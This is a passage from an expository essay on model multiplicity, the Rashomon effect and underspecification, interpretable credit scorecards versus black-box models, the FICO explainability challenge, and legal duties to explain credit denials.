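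His remedy was to fit a model to many altered copies of the data and average the predictions, as a random forest does with trees. He cited Arena and colleagues (2000), who used this method to separate toxic from nontoxic chemicals. Each of their logistic regressions used four of 15 variables. On a test set, the averaged model was significantly more accurate than a single four-variable model, and it was also more stable.

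For numerical predictions, simple algebra shows why averaging helps. If f̄ is the average of several models' predictions fₖ and y is the true value, then

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fₖ − y)² − average of (fₖ − f̄)².

The squared error of the averaged prediction is therefore the average of the models' squared errors minus a measure of how much their predictions differ. Suppose two models predict 10 and 20, and the truth is 10. Their squared errors are 0 and 100, or 50 on average, while the averaged prediction of 15 has a squared error of 25. Averaging protects an analyst who doesn't know which model is best, but it can do worse than the best model, as it does here, where the first model was exactly right.

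Averaging also does little for someone who wants to interpret the model. The average of the three equations above is another linear equation, with 14 variables instead of five, and its coefficient for variable 8 is −4.6, which differs from that variable's coefficient in any of the originals. Breiman presented averaging as only one possible fix, and said that the effect of multiplicity on people's conclusions needed serious attention.

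### A problem for both cultures

Breiman used the Rashomon effect to argue against data modeling, since models that contradict one another can all pass its standard checks. A data modeler could answer that the analyst should have known more about the mechanism behind the data before choosing a model.

Even when a data model is correct, the data may not determine its parameters. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, simulated an epidemic from a standard formula and then fitted the same formula to the early cases. The formula has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person is infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and the data determine only this difference. A growth rate of 0.1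 per day fits β = 0.6 with D = 2, but also β = 0.2 with D = 10. About 1.5 percent of the population would be infected at the peak in the first case and about 15 percent in the second. Epidemiologists deal with this by using other evidence, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus.

The Rashomon effect also limits the usefulness of test accuracy, Breiman's preferred criterion, because we can't use it to choose among equally accurate models. The choice hardly matters for the average error on new cases from the same source, but it can matter a great deal under *distribution shift*, when the conditions of use differ from those of training and testing. For example, if two inputs are always equal in the training data, a model that relies on one will make the same predictions as a model that relies on the other until someone uses them where the inputs differ.

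D'Amour and colleagues found that linear models, too, can perform about equally well on one population but differently on another. Their real-world example closely resembles Breiman's regressions. Geneticists use linear models to predict traits such as pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants are almost interchangeable, so geneticists commonly sort them into clusters and use one from each. The team built 1,000 models with different choices from the clusters, using mostly British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. The models did about equally well on a British test set, but their performance varied far more on participants the study classed as "non-British". A model's rank on the first group was only weakly correlated with its rank on the second (0.135).

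### Networks that differ only in the random seed

Most of the 2020 study was about deep networks. D'Amour and colleagues called a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that did equally well on an ordinary test set. To detect this, they trained a network several times on the same data, changing little except the random seed, which controls random choices such as the starting weights. They confirmed that the copies had nearly the same test accuracy, then gave them a *stress test*, a set of cases chosen to check some behavior that matters in practice.

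They looked for differences between the copies because a network can also fail a stress test for reasons other than underspecification. Surgeons often draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous. The ink helps any network trained on such photographs predict well, so all the copies should fail in much the same way on photographs without it. Underspecification should instead make some copies fail worse than others.

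For their vision experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. They also fine-tuned (trained further on a particular task) 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already been trained on a much bigger collection. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in parentheses. ObjectNet consists of new photographs of familiar objects in varied settings, and the last four rows use ImageNet pictures distorted as strongly as the benchmark allows.

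| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on standard ones. An engineer who trained one network could easily have gotten 17 percent or 22 percent on the pixelated images, and could not have told which from the standard score. The correlations between standard accuracy and accuracy on the distorted images were too weak to distinguish from zero.

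The copies of ResNet-50 differed most on extreme distortions, where none was accurate enough to be useful. On ObjectNet, which is closer to ordinary use, their accuracy varied by only a fraction of a percentage point. BiT was much more accurate on every stress test, so a larger network and more data clearly helped. But its copies varied more than ResNet-50's on images with altered contrast, even though they had all started from the same pretrained network, which probably made them more alike.

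The medical experiment used a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies on images from the United States and India and tested them on a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The AUC, the probability that a network gives a diseased eye a higher score than a healthy one, varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, so some of the extra variation was likely due to chance. The difference was still significant after they allowed for this (z = 2.47; a difference this large would occur by chance about seven times in a thousand).

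They also compared two copies' predicted risks with how often patients had the disease. The relationship was nearly the same for both copies on the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the fifth. A clinic with the new camera could therefore get different risk estimates depending on which copy it received. The evidence is limited to ten copies and one new camera, and a similar experiment on skin photographs was less conclusive. Of the four skin types examined, only one showed more variation than chance would readily explain (p = 0.03).

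### Why averaging is not enough

In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) wrote that he realized only after finishing the study that Breiman's 100 runs had been a small version of it. He compared the Rashomon effect to a familiar problem in causal inference, where several causal explanations can imply exactly the same observations, so collecting more observations of the same kind doesn't help tell them apart.

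D'Amour thinks the problem has grown as models have become more accurate, even though one might expect a model that imitates nature very closely to work as nature does. The gains in vision and language came from *overparameterized* networks, which have more adjustable parameters than training cases, and there turned out to be many more ways of predicting well than people had imagined. Some image classifiers rely on patterns that people can't see, or on an object's texture more than its shape.

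He also doubted Breiman's remedy of averaging models. Averaging contradictory causal models rarely produces the right one, and he thought the same could be true of predictors. In the 2020 study, averaging more copies of ResNet-50 steadily improved accuracy on standard images and tended to help on the stress tests too. On pixelated images, though, the average of all 50 never did as well as the best single copy. The earlier example of two predictions, 10 and 20, shows the same effect on a smaller scale. But averaging is still a sensible choice when an engineer has no pixelated test images with which to find the best copy.

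D'Amour concluded that analysts have to say more precisely what they require of a model, using stress tests, knowledge of the subject, and better data collection. Meeting these requirements may reduce accuracy only slightly. One model in the 2020 study predicted kidney injury from hospital records, and its copies depended to different degrees on the time of day, which partly reflects staff routines. When D'Amour and colleagues removed the time stamps and retrained the model, it predicted just as well on the ordinary test set.

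### Later evidence, including language models

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated the kinds of randomness in training by training groups of 100 small networks on five data sets. In some groups they varied only the starting weights, in others only the order of the training data, and in others only dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They then kept the networks in the *Rashomon set*, those whose error was within ε of the lowest in the group, for values of ε from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

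They counted a test image as ambiguous if at least two networks in the set labeled it differently. Up to about 50 percent of the images were ambiguous on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, but usually fewer than 20 percent were on pictures of clothing. One network out of 100 giving a different label is enough to make an image ambiguous, so these percentages are less alarming than they sound. In the 2020 study, two copies of ResNet-50 chosen at random gave different labels to 16 percent of the standard ImageNet images. That is still a lot for networks with the same overall accuracy, and a person affected by one of those decisions might reasonably object that it depended on a random seed.

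Apicella and colleagues also found that a larger Rashomon set does not necessarily mean more disagreement. On tabular data, varying the starting weights often left fewer networks in the set than varying the data order did, but those networks disagreed more often. The number of good models is therefore a poor measure of how much they disagree. The study used ordinary test data, so it doesn't show how the networks would differ under changed conditions.

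The most thorough of these experiments on language models is still the one from 2020, in which D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, a model with 340 million parameters, five times from scratch and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models had similar accuracy, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their scores and human ratings. In the stress test, the models compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with versions about a man or a woman. In some models, the difference between the scores for the male and female versions had a correlation of 0.7 with the actual share of women in each profession, while in others the correlation was only 0.3. Both the original training and the fine-tuning contributed to the variation.

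The newer evidence is thin. *Persuasion Index* (2026) reports ten fine-tunings of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to classify texts for persuasion. On one data set, accuracy stayed near 51 percent, with a standard deviation of two points. Recall, the share of positive cases the model detected, averaged 59 percent, with a standard deviation of 26 points. This shows that models with similar accuracy can behave very differently, but models with an accuracy of about one half may simply not have learned the task. Apicella and colleagues cite Bogaert and colleagues (2024), who found that language models with similar accuracy but different training settings can yield quite different explanations for the same input.

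Cost is one reason for the lack of evidence. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which compares three random seeds to see whether they change a model's cognitive biases, notes that such comparisons are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. Training one from scratch costs far more. There is therefore too little evidence to say whether the largest current models vary as much as BERT did.

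### Whether one of the good models is simple

Rudin argues that the Rashomon effect, which Breiman himself observed, conflicts with his Occam dilemma, the idea that gaining accuracy means giving up simplicity. If very many models are about equally accurate, some of them are probably simple, which would weaken Breiman's case for black boxes.

Her argument, which builds on work with Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr, treats models as points in a space where similar functions lie close together. If the Rashomon set is large enough, it contains balls, each consisting of a good complex model and everything within some distance of it. Simple functions can often approximate complex ones, as a smooth curve can roughly follow a wiggly one. Each ball then contains a simple function, which is nearly as accurate as the rest because it is in the Rashomon set.

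Random noise in the outcomes makes this more likely. When two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, a very flexible model will overfit. The analyst has to restrict the search to simpler models, and a larger fraction of those are about equally good. Rudin saw something like this from 2007 onward, when she predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York from dispatchers' typed notes and cable records going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The power company's engineers could also see what the simpler model was doing and point out errors in the data, which improved its accuracy.

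The argument works only if the set of good complex models is large in Rudin's sense and simple functions approximate those models closely. A large number of good models is not enough, because many good models of one kind do not show that another kind would do as well. Breiman's five-variable regressions, for example, are all simple, and even if thousands of them are equally good, a random forest might beat every one.

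It also depends on what counts as simple. Rudin thinks Breiman considered only linear models and the trees his own program could grow. That program chose one question at a time and didn't search for the best whole tree, which would have taken too much computation in 1984. Current programs can find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes. Rudin also counts as simple those models that add up a separate curve for each variable, so that the predicted risk of reoffending can fall with age and then level off. Her other evidence includes credit scorecards, which Hoadley had already defended against Breiman in 2001.

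Breiman's own comparisons of forests with single trees partly fit Rudin's account. The forest's advantage was small for diabetes, where the outcome is hard to predict, and large for printed letters, which have a definite right answer. But on a small data set about types of glass, both had high error rates and the forest was much better, at 22.0 percent against 30.4. This doesn't refute Rudin, because a modern program might find a better tree for the glass data. It does suggest that a high error rate alone doesn't guarantee that a simple model will be good enough.

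If there are many good simple models, the analyst still has to decide which one to believe. To find out which variables matter, Rudin recommends fitting many good models to many resampled versions of the data and reporting the range of importance each variable receives. In the hepatitis data, this could show that variable 12 is important in some good models and dispensable in others.

### Images and text

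Rudin limits her claim mainly to tabular data with noisy outcomes. She classes vision and language as "non-noisy" problems. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so its label is not random in the way that a patient's survival is. She says that extremely complex neural networks dominate these problems and suggests that the Rashomon effect may be weaker there.

The experiments with random seeds suggest that these fields can also have many equally good models. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 had almost the same accuracy, and so did most of the small networks trained on CIFAR-10. But there are probably so many good networks more because of surplus parameters than because of noise, and surplus parameters give no reason to expect that any of the networks is simple. The requirement that simple functions come close to complex ones also seems to fail for raw images. A chair can appear anywhere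 in a picture, at any size and from any angle, so a short formula based on individual pixels has little chance of recognizing it.

A simple rule might do well on some problems involving images or text, as well as tables, when the outcome is uncertain. Even a perfect photograph of a patient's retina leaves it uncertain whether she will lose her sight within five years, and whether a text is persuasive depends partly on who reads it. But a simple rule would probably need inputs like the width of a blood vessel, which a doctor or another network would first have to extract from the image. For recognizing ordinary objects, Rudin's argument provides no readable substitute for a network, and an engineer with 50 equally accurate networks has to find some other way to distinguish between them.

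## Credit scoring: whether accuracy costs interpretability

Breiman and Hoadley had already argued in 2001 about whether a readable model can predict as well as an opaque one. Hoadley's evidence came from his work at Fair, Isaac, whose customers wanted credit scoring models they could read.

Breiman named the *Occam dilemma* after the maxim that simpler explanations are better, and he illustrated it with grades. He gave a single decision tree an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and a random forest an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He supported the tree's A+ with an example from Colorado, where he had studied why criminal cases took so long. He put a large tree on an overhead projector and explained it to the assembled judges. One branch separated District N from the other districts because its delays were longer. Breiman made no comment, but on his way out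 he heard one judge tell another that he had always known the people in District N were dragging their feet.

The B for prediction came from his comparisons of trees with forests on ten data sets. Three of them, with the percentage of test cases each method got wrong, were:

| Data set | Inputs | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Satellite images | 36 | 14.8 | 8.6 |
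| Handwritten digits | 256 | 17.1 | 6.2 |

Breiman concluded that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors." He advised analysts to go for accuracy first and then try to understand why the model works.

A tree is only one kind of readable model, so the table alone can't support such a general claim. Breiman also had somewhat broader evidence from an earlier project, which had run 18 classifiers, some of them linear, on four of the same data sets. His forest ranked first on all four. But these comparisons were between general-purpose methods using the inputs that came with the data, whereas Hoadley's colleagues put much of their effort into the inputs.

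### How Fair, Isaac built a scorecard

In Hoadley's simplified example, a bank wants to predict which of its credit card customers will avoid severe delinquency over the next six months. It has 24 inputs for each customer, the last 12 monthly bills and the last 12 payments. As in logistic regression, the bank estimates log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that a customer avoids severe delinquency.

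The engineers first turned the 24 numbers into quantities a banker would recognize. They worked out how many months behind the customer was at each date, and from that series they calculated, for example, how often in the last six months she had been more than two months behind. The firm called such quantities *characteristics*. There could be thousands, and the engineers screened them down to about 100.

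Next they divided the customers into about ten segments, using what amounted to a small decision tree. They made a scorecard for each segment by cutting every characteristic into about ten ranges and giving each range points. A customer's score was the sum of her points. With 100 characteristics, ten ranges and ten segments, the original 24 inputs had become 100 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 features.

A model with 10,000 features can still be readable, because each customer belongs to one segment and falls into one range of each characteristic. No more than 100 of the features therefore apply to her, and a typical scorecard used only about 15 characteristics. Anyone with the card could look up her points and add them. The ranges also let the model fit nonlinear relationships, since the points could rise steeply over the first few missed payments and then level off.

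Logistic regression was not generally available in the 1960s, so the engineers chose the points that maximized a measure called divergence:

D = 2 (mean score of good payers − mean score of bad payers)² / (variance among good payers + variance among bad payers).

If good payers average 660 and bad payers 600, and the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 40, then D = 2 × 60² / (40² + 40²) = 2.25. D rises when the two averages move apart or when the scores within each group are less spread out. The engineers used no significance tests or formal tests of fit. They judged a scorecard by its performance on a test sample and did not claim that the formula was correct.

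This was algorithmic modeling by Breiman's definition, yet the clients could understand the result. *Considerations Across Three Cultures* (Eloyan and Rose, 2021) later gave such cases their own category by splitting the algorithmic culture into interpretable algorithms and complex ones.

The firm also practiced what Hoadley called *score engineering*, constraining or adjusting the points for reasons outside the sample. For certain kinds of delinquency, the score had to fall as the delinquency got worse. Suppose that the few customers in the sample with four missed payments repaid slightly better than those with three. An unconstrained fit would give more points for four missed payments than for three, and a lender would have trouble defending that to a customer or a regulator. The engineers also shrank the points for some characteristics and enlarged them for others, to correct for known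 weaknesses in the data. These constraints make the model fit the sample a little worse, but they need not make it less accurate on new customers, because the irregularities they remove may well be noise.

### The Fat Scorecard

Hoadley's best evidence is a model he called the Fat Scorecard. He ran an ordinary logistic regression on the ranges of up to 36 characteristics. All the versions that used between 27 and 36 characteristics did equally well on the test sample, so he kept the one with 27. Only one of its 162 weights was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Adding adjustments for particular groups of customers did not improve it. The Fat Scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had earlier built on the same data.

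A model can predict well even when hardly any of its weights is significant. Many credit characteristics carry overlapping information, as variables 12 and 17 did in the hepatitis data. The data may determine the total for a group of related characteristics quite precisely but not how to divide it among them, so each weight has a wide margin of error while the customer's score does not. A textbook procedure that removed the insignificant weights would have removed most of the model. The Fat Scorecard beat a traditional, thinner scorecard on Hoadley's original test sample and on three more taken one, two and three years later.

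The scorecard is interpretable in the sense that a person can follow exactly how its 162 weights produce a score. But the individual weights reveal very little about why people fall behind on their bills, and Hoadley called their confidence intervals useless.

He did not publish the error rates, and he wrote that he could not claim the approach would work for every data set. Later neural networks might also do better than the one tested. Still, this was a direct comparison on real data, and the readable model was no less accurate.

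Hoadley generalized from such experiences in what he called the "Ping-Pong theorem". He claimed that if Fair, Isaac gave Breiman its data and told him how well its best model performed, Breiman could build a random forest that did better. If Breiman then told the firm how well the forest performed, the firm could build a segmented scorecard that beat the forest. This is a conjecture, supported only by the firm's record in such contests. Repeated attempts to beat a known score can also overfit the test sample, a danger that Hoadley raised elsewhere in his comment. He also admitted that the firm might need more characteristics, ranges and segments to beat the forest. A scorecard that grew with every round would eventually be as hard to read as a forest, so the conjecture is useful only if the contest ends after a few rounds.

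### The tree shown to the clients

Breiman replied that the Fair, Isaac method was an exception, though he did not discuss the Fat Scorecard. He agreed that a company could sell interpretability to clients who like to know what is going on. He then described a computer scientist who had joined a large money management company and set up a group that picked stocks using large neural networks. When Breiman asked how he explained the networks to clients, the man said that his group fitted decision trees to the networks' inputs and outputs and showed the clients the trees. "Keeps them happy!" he added. Breiman concluded that in both stock prediction and credit rating the priority is accuracy, and interpretability is "a secondary goal that can be finessed."

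Such a tree is now called a *surrogate*. It is a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of an opaque model's output produced separately from the computation that made it. To build one, an analyst might run 1,000 past cases through the network and record its predictions. She then grows a tree to reproduce those predictions from the same inputs, without using the actual stock returns. She can measure the tree's fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the network, on further cases.

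A tree with high fidelity is a good summary of how the network behaves on cases like these. It might show, for instance, that the network usually favors companies with rising earnings. It doesn't show that the network uses earnings, because the network may rely on another input that rises and falls with them. It also doesn't show what the network would do in a market unlike the ones in the data. Nor is high fidelity evidence that the predictions are accurate, since a tree can match a network's predictions perfectly when they are all wrong.

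The best-known attack on this practice is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018; journal version 2019). Rudin pointed out that if a surrogate matched the original model completely, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90 percent of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and she argued that people then cannot trust the explanations or the model. This is a little too strong, because a firm can check whether the two models agree on a particular case. But they could give the same answer for different reasons, so her objection to trusting the explanations is still hard to answer.

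Rudin's example is predicting whether someone will be arrested again after release from jail. Most such models use age and criminal history and leave out race. Both were correlated with race in the data she had worked with, so a surrogate could imitate a model's predictions fairly well with a rule about race, even though the model doesn't use race. Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS might not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. Outsiders can't inspect the COMPAS formula, so it could still depend on race, but the surrogate couldn't settle whether it did.

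COMPAS also shows that secrecy, as well as complexity, can make a model opaque. According to Rudin, a model with three short rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, so the courts gain no accuracy from the opacity. They also risk clerical mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 entries per person, and if people mistype 1 percent of them, about 73 percent of the forms will contain at least one error. A defendant who could see the calculation would have a better chance of finding such an error.

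Defenders of post-hoc explanation can point to cases where people found it useful. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) describes several involving IBM's free software for explaining models. In one, a company used a language model to sort customer complaints into a few hundred categories. The model was right almost 95 percent of the time, but the staff distrusted it because nobody could explain its mistakes. Experts considered about 80 percent of the explanations of those mistakes from IBM's method reasonable, compared with 40 percent from an earlier method. This is evidence that the explanations were plausible, but it doesn't show that they were faithful to the model, and a plausible explanation would satisfy a client even if it were unfaithful.

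In another of IBM's cases, engineers at a chip manufacturer acted on what they learned from a decision tree, whereas the money manager had used his trees only for display. The engineers wanted a small tree that they could read, so the team used an accurate neural network to help train one, which raised the tree's performance by about 13 percent. The engineers then used what they learned to control certain pressures and acid concentrations more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3 percent.

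### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO, formerly Fair, Isaac, held a public contest in explainable machine learning. It released about 10,000 anonymized applications by homeowners for a line of credit, each with 23 inputs. Entrants had to predict whether each borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and to explain both their model and its individual predictions.

IBM won with two rules of three conditions each. *TED* (2018), a paper on another IBM method for teaching models to give explanations, prints one of them. The rule selects applicants with at least 23 satisfactory accounts, an external risk estimate of at least 70 (higher is safer), and a balance of no more than 63 percent on their revolving credit. Arya and colleagues put the accuracy of the two rules together at 72 percent, compared with about 74 percent for the best model of any kind.

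FICO's judging emphasized usability over accuracy. Data scientists saw the explanations without the model's predictions and tried to work out what the model had predicted. Their accuracy counted for 70 percent of the score and their speed for 30 percent. IBM's two short rules had an obvious advantage in this test. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) objected that the task did not require good explanations, since an uninterpretable algorithm that supplied accurate predictions could also do well. The result shows that people could apply IBM's rules quickly and correctly, but not that they understood more about credit.

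A team led from Duke University, which included Rudin, won a separate award from FICO for a model much closer to Hoadley's scorecards. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes how the team sorted the 23 inputs into ten groups, such as past delinquency or length of credit history. Each group has a small scorecard that produces a probability of default, and a weighted sum of these ten probabilities gives the final probability.

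The team constrained the model so that its predictions changed in sensible directions. For the external risk estimate, where lower is worse, the model starts at −1.094 points and adds 0.782 if the estimate is below 64, another 0.748 if it is below 71, another 0.595 if it is below 76, and another 0.768 if it is below 81. The team did not allow any of these four amounts to be negative, so a worse estimate can never lower the predicted risk. An applicant with an estimate of 33 meets all four conditions and gets 1.799 points, while an applicant with an estimate of 78 meets only the last and gets −0.326.

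*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compares the model with others by tenfold cross-validation. The table gives each model's percentage of correct predictions, both with the inputs as FICO supplied them and after the team had divided them into ranges.

| Model | Original inputs | Inputs cut into ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Duke's two-layer scorecard | not applicable | 73.8 |
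| Logistic regression | 69.9 | 73.1 |
| Single decision tree | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| Random forest | 67.9 | 69.7 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| Two-layer neural network | 68.4 | 73.1 |

The scorecard beat XGBoost and the neural network by less than one percentage point, while each model's accuracy varied by about two points from one tenth of the data to another. So the readable model did about as well as the best opaque ones, which is enough to support Hoadley's argument. Cutting the inputs into ranges, as Fair, Isaac had done since the 1960s, made a much bigger difference than the choice between these three models, adding 4.7 points to the neural network's accuracy and 3.2 to logistic regression's. Part of the gain may come from missing values, which FICO had coded as −7, −8 and −9, because a model that treats these codes as ordinary numbers will handle them incorrectly.

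The random forest did worse than the single tree in both columns, whereas Breiman's forests had beaten his trees on all ten of his data sets. The Duke team ran these comparisons itself and had an interest in the outcome, and someone else might have gotten better results from the forest by adjusting its settings. Every method was right less than 75 percent of the time, and guessing would be right about half the time, since about half of the borrowers in the data defaulted. Presumably much of what decides whether people repay, such as a future illness or layoff, is not in their credit files. If so, a complex model can't be much more accurate than a simple one, as Rudin argued in 2025 about noisy outcomes in general.

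Extreme simplicity can still make a model less accurate and less useful, although more moderate simplification did not on these data. The Duke team measured the rule-finding method behind IBM's entry at 71.1 percent accuracy, 2.7 points below the team's own model, or about 270 more mistakes in 10,000 applications. Two rules also divide applicants into only two groups. A lender needs a full ranking, which a scorecard provides, to set interest rates or move its cutoff.

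### Who constructs the inputs

Chen and colleagues gave a reason, besides noise, why Rudin's claim holds mainly for tabular data. Each of FICO's 23 inputs was interpretable by itself, so the algorithm did not have to construct a representation of the problem. They wrote that most methods tend to perform almost equally well on inputs like these.

Much of the work in credit scoring thus happens before any algorithm runs. Fair, Isaac's engineers turned bills and payments into characteristics by hand, as Breiman turned mass spectra into 1,500 questions about chlorine. Nobody has managed to write an equivalent list for photographs, and a deep network constructs its own from the pixels. The digits in Breiman's table are a small example. Each of their 256 inputs is the gray level of one pixel, which means nothing by itself, and the forest was almost 11 percentage points more accurate than the single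 tree. The FICO result therefore gives no reason to expect a short, readable model to recognize faces or write text. Rudin thought researchers could build some kinds of interpretability into vision networks without losing accuracy, but she acknowledged that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

Even the FICO models are less transparent than they look. IBM's printed rule and the Duke scorecard both use the external risk estimate, another company's score that summarizes other risk markers. A reader can see that an applicant lost points for an estimate of 60, but not why the estimate was 60.

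Who gets to read the model also matters. Hoadley's scorecards were interpretable to lenders and regulators, but credit bureaus do not publish how they calculate a consumer's score. Chen and colleagues (2021) describe a consumer who is praised for using little of her credit but warned that having fewer than five accounts makes her look risky. She can't tell whether opening another account would help. The team suspected that FICO might prefer to keep its model secret even if a readable one were equally accurate, and was not certain that its entry had served FICO's needs as well as those of FICO's customers.

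### What lenders must tell applicants

Breiman thought that interpretability could be sidestepped in credit rating, but American lenders already had a legal duty to give reasons for denials when he wrote. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that turns down an application to send the applicant an adverse-action notice with specific reasons. Those reasons must accurately describe the "factors actually considered or scored," in the wording quoted by Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023).

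A scorecard provides such reasons directly. In one demonstration, the Duke model predicts a 95.2 percent risk of default for an applicant. The reasons given are past delinquencies and accounts that are too new on average. They come from the two groups of inputs that added the most risk, and the two largest items within each group. An opaque model does not automatically violate the rule, which concerns the reasons and not the type of model. But a lender that takes its reasons from a surrogate may cite a factor that the original model did not use.

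The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, confirmed in a 2022 circular that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even if they rely on complex algorithms. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders may not tick a reason on the bureau's sample form unless it accurately identifies why they refused.

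Neither circular is still in force. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular among the documents the bureau withdrew on May 12, 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) lists the 2023 circular. The bureau left open the possibility of restoring some of the withdrawn documents. According to Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), it described the withdrawal in its notice as "not necessarily final."

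The withdrawal did not change the statute or Regulation B, so the duty to give accurate reasons remains. The National Consumer Law Center explains that consumers' lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court (NCLC, 2025). The bureau did amend Regulation B in April 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the notices. The most important of the three ended the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal effects on different groups.

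One source, Liput's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026), reports that the bureau issued newer guidance on complex algorithms, Circular 2026-03, in May 2026. Liput runs a company that sells risk-management services to lenders, and his description closely matches the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so he may have confused the two. His report needs confirmation from the bureau.

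The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions, and in February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on what this means for credit scores. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the scoring company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

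The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data about her would have changed the result. This is a *counterfactual* explanation, for example that she would have gotten the contract with one fewer missed payment. A company can find one by changing an input and running the model again. Because the explanation then describes the model itself and not a surrogate, Rudin's objection about fidelity does not apply. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* notes that a counterfactual can also reveal that a model breaks a sensible constraint, which gives the applicant grounds to contest the decision. For example, she could reasonably complain if she learned that a more recent missed payment would have helped her. But many different changes may reverse the same refusal, and a company that reports only one of them tells her little about how the model treats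 everyone else.

The EU's AI Act goes further by regulating the system as well as the explanation. It classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers must document these systems, design them so that people can oversee them, and make them transparent enough for lenders to interpret the output and use it properly. The Act does not require a model as simple as a scorecard. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026, moved the date for uses such as credit scoring to December 2, 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

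## Prediction under changed conditions: vCJD and pneumonia

Apart from Hoadley's three later samples, the credit-scoring comparisons tested models on borrowers much like those in the training data. In his 2001 reply to Breiman, Cox objected that much prediction concerns cases unlike those in the training data.

He accepted that a black box may be the better choice when new cases closely resemble old ones, though he said this went "somewhat against the grain". His examples were short-term economic forecasting and real-time flood forecasting. Someone forecasting a river's level a few hours ahead has many earlier records from the same river and can recalibrate the formula if its errors start to grow.

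Cox then gave two examples of a different kind of prediction: how many people in the UK would get variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), the human form of mad cow disease, and how the number of cancers in the United States would change if doctors used 10 percent fewer X-rays. Nobody had data on a completed vCJD epidemic, or on a United States with fewer X-rays. Cox thought such predictions become increasingly tentative without links to other sources of information and some understanding of the underlying process.

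### Where Breiman agreed

Breiman quoted this passage in his rejoinder and answered, "I agree." He would use a data model himself in some cases, including urgent policy decisions with too little data.

Breiman's next section began, "From here on we part company." He read Cox as defending data models to the exclusion of everything else and leaving algorithms only short-term forecasting. This was a little unfair, since Cox had written that excluding Breiman's kind of work would be an "impoverished" view of statistics. More specifically, Breiman complained that none of the four worked examples he had looked at in a textbook by Cox and Nanny Wermuth, one of them a study of 68 diabetes patients, reported predictive accuracy. Because a model of the underlying process can also be wrong, he wanted some measure of how wrong it was.

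Hoadley raised the problem of changing conditions from his experience in business. He wrote that a test sample is supposed to represent the people a lender will deal with in the future, but it is usually a random sample of the current population, and "things do change." Fair, Isaac therefore monitored its models and rebuilt some of its core products every 18 to 24 months. Hoadley also suggested building models that no single variable dominates, because a dominant variable's relation to the outcome might change. Breiman agreed that a model has to change to stay accurate in a new context. He thought this required new data from that context, but not necessarily a new way of building models.

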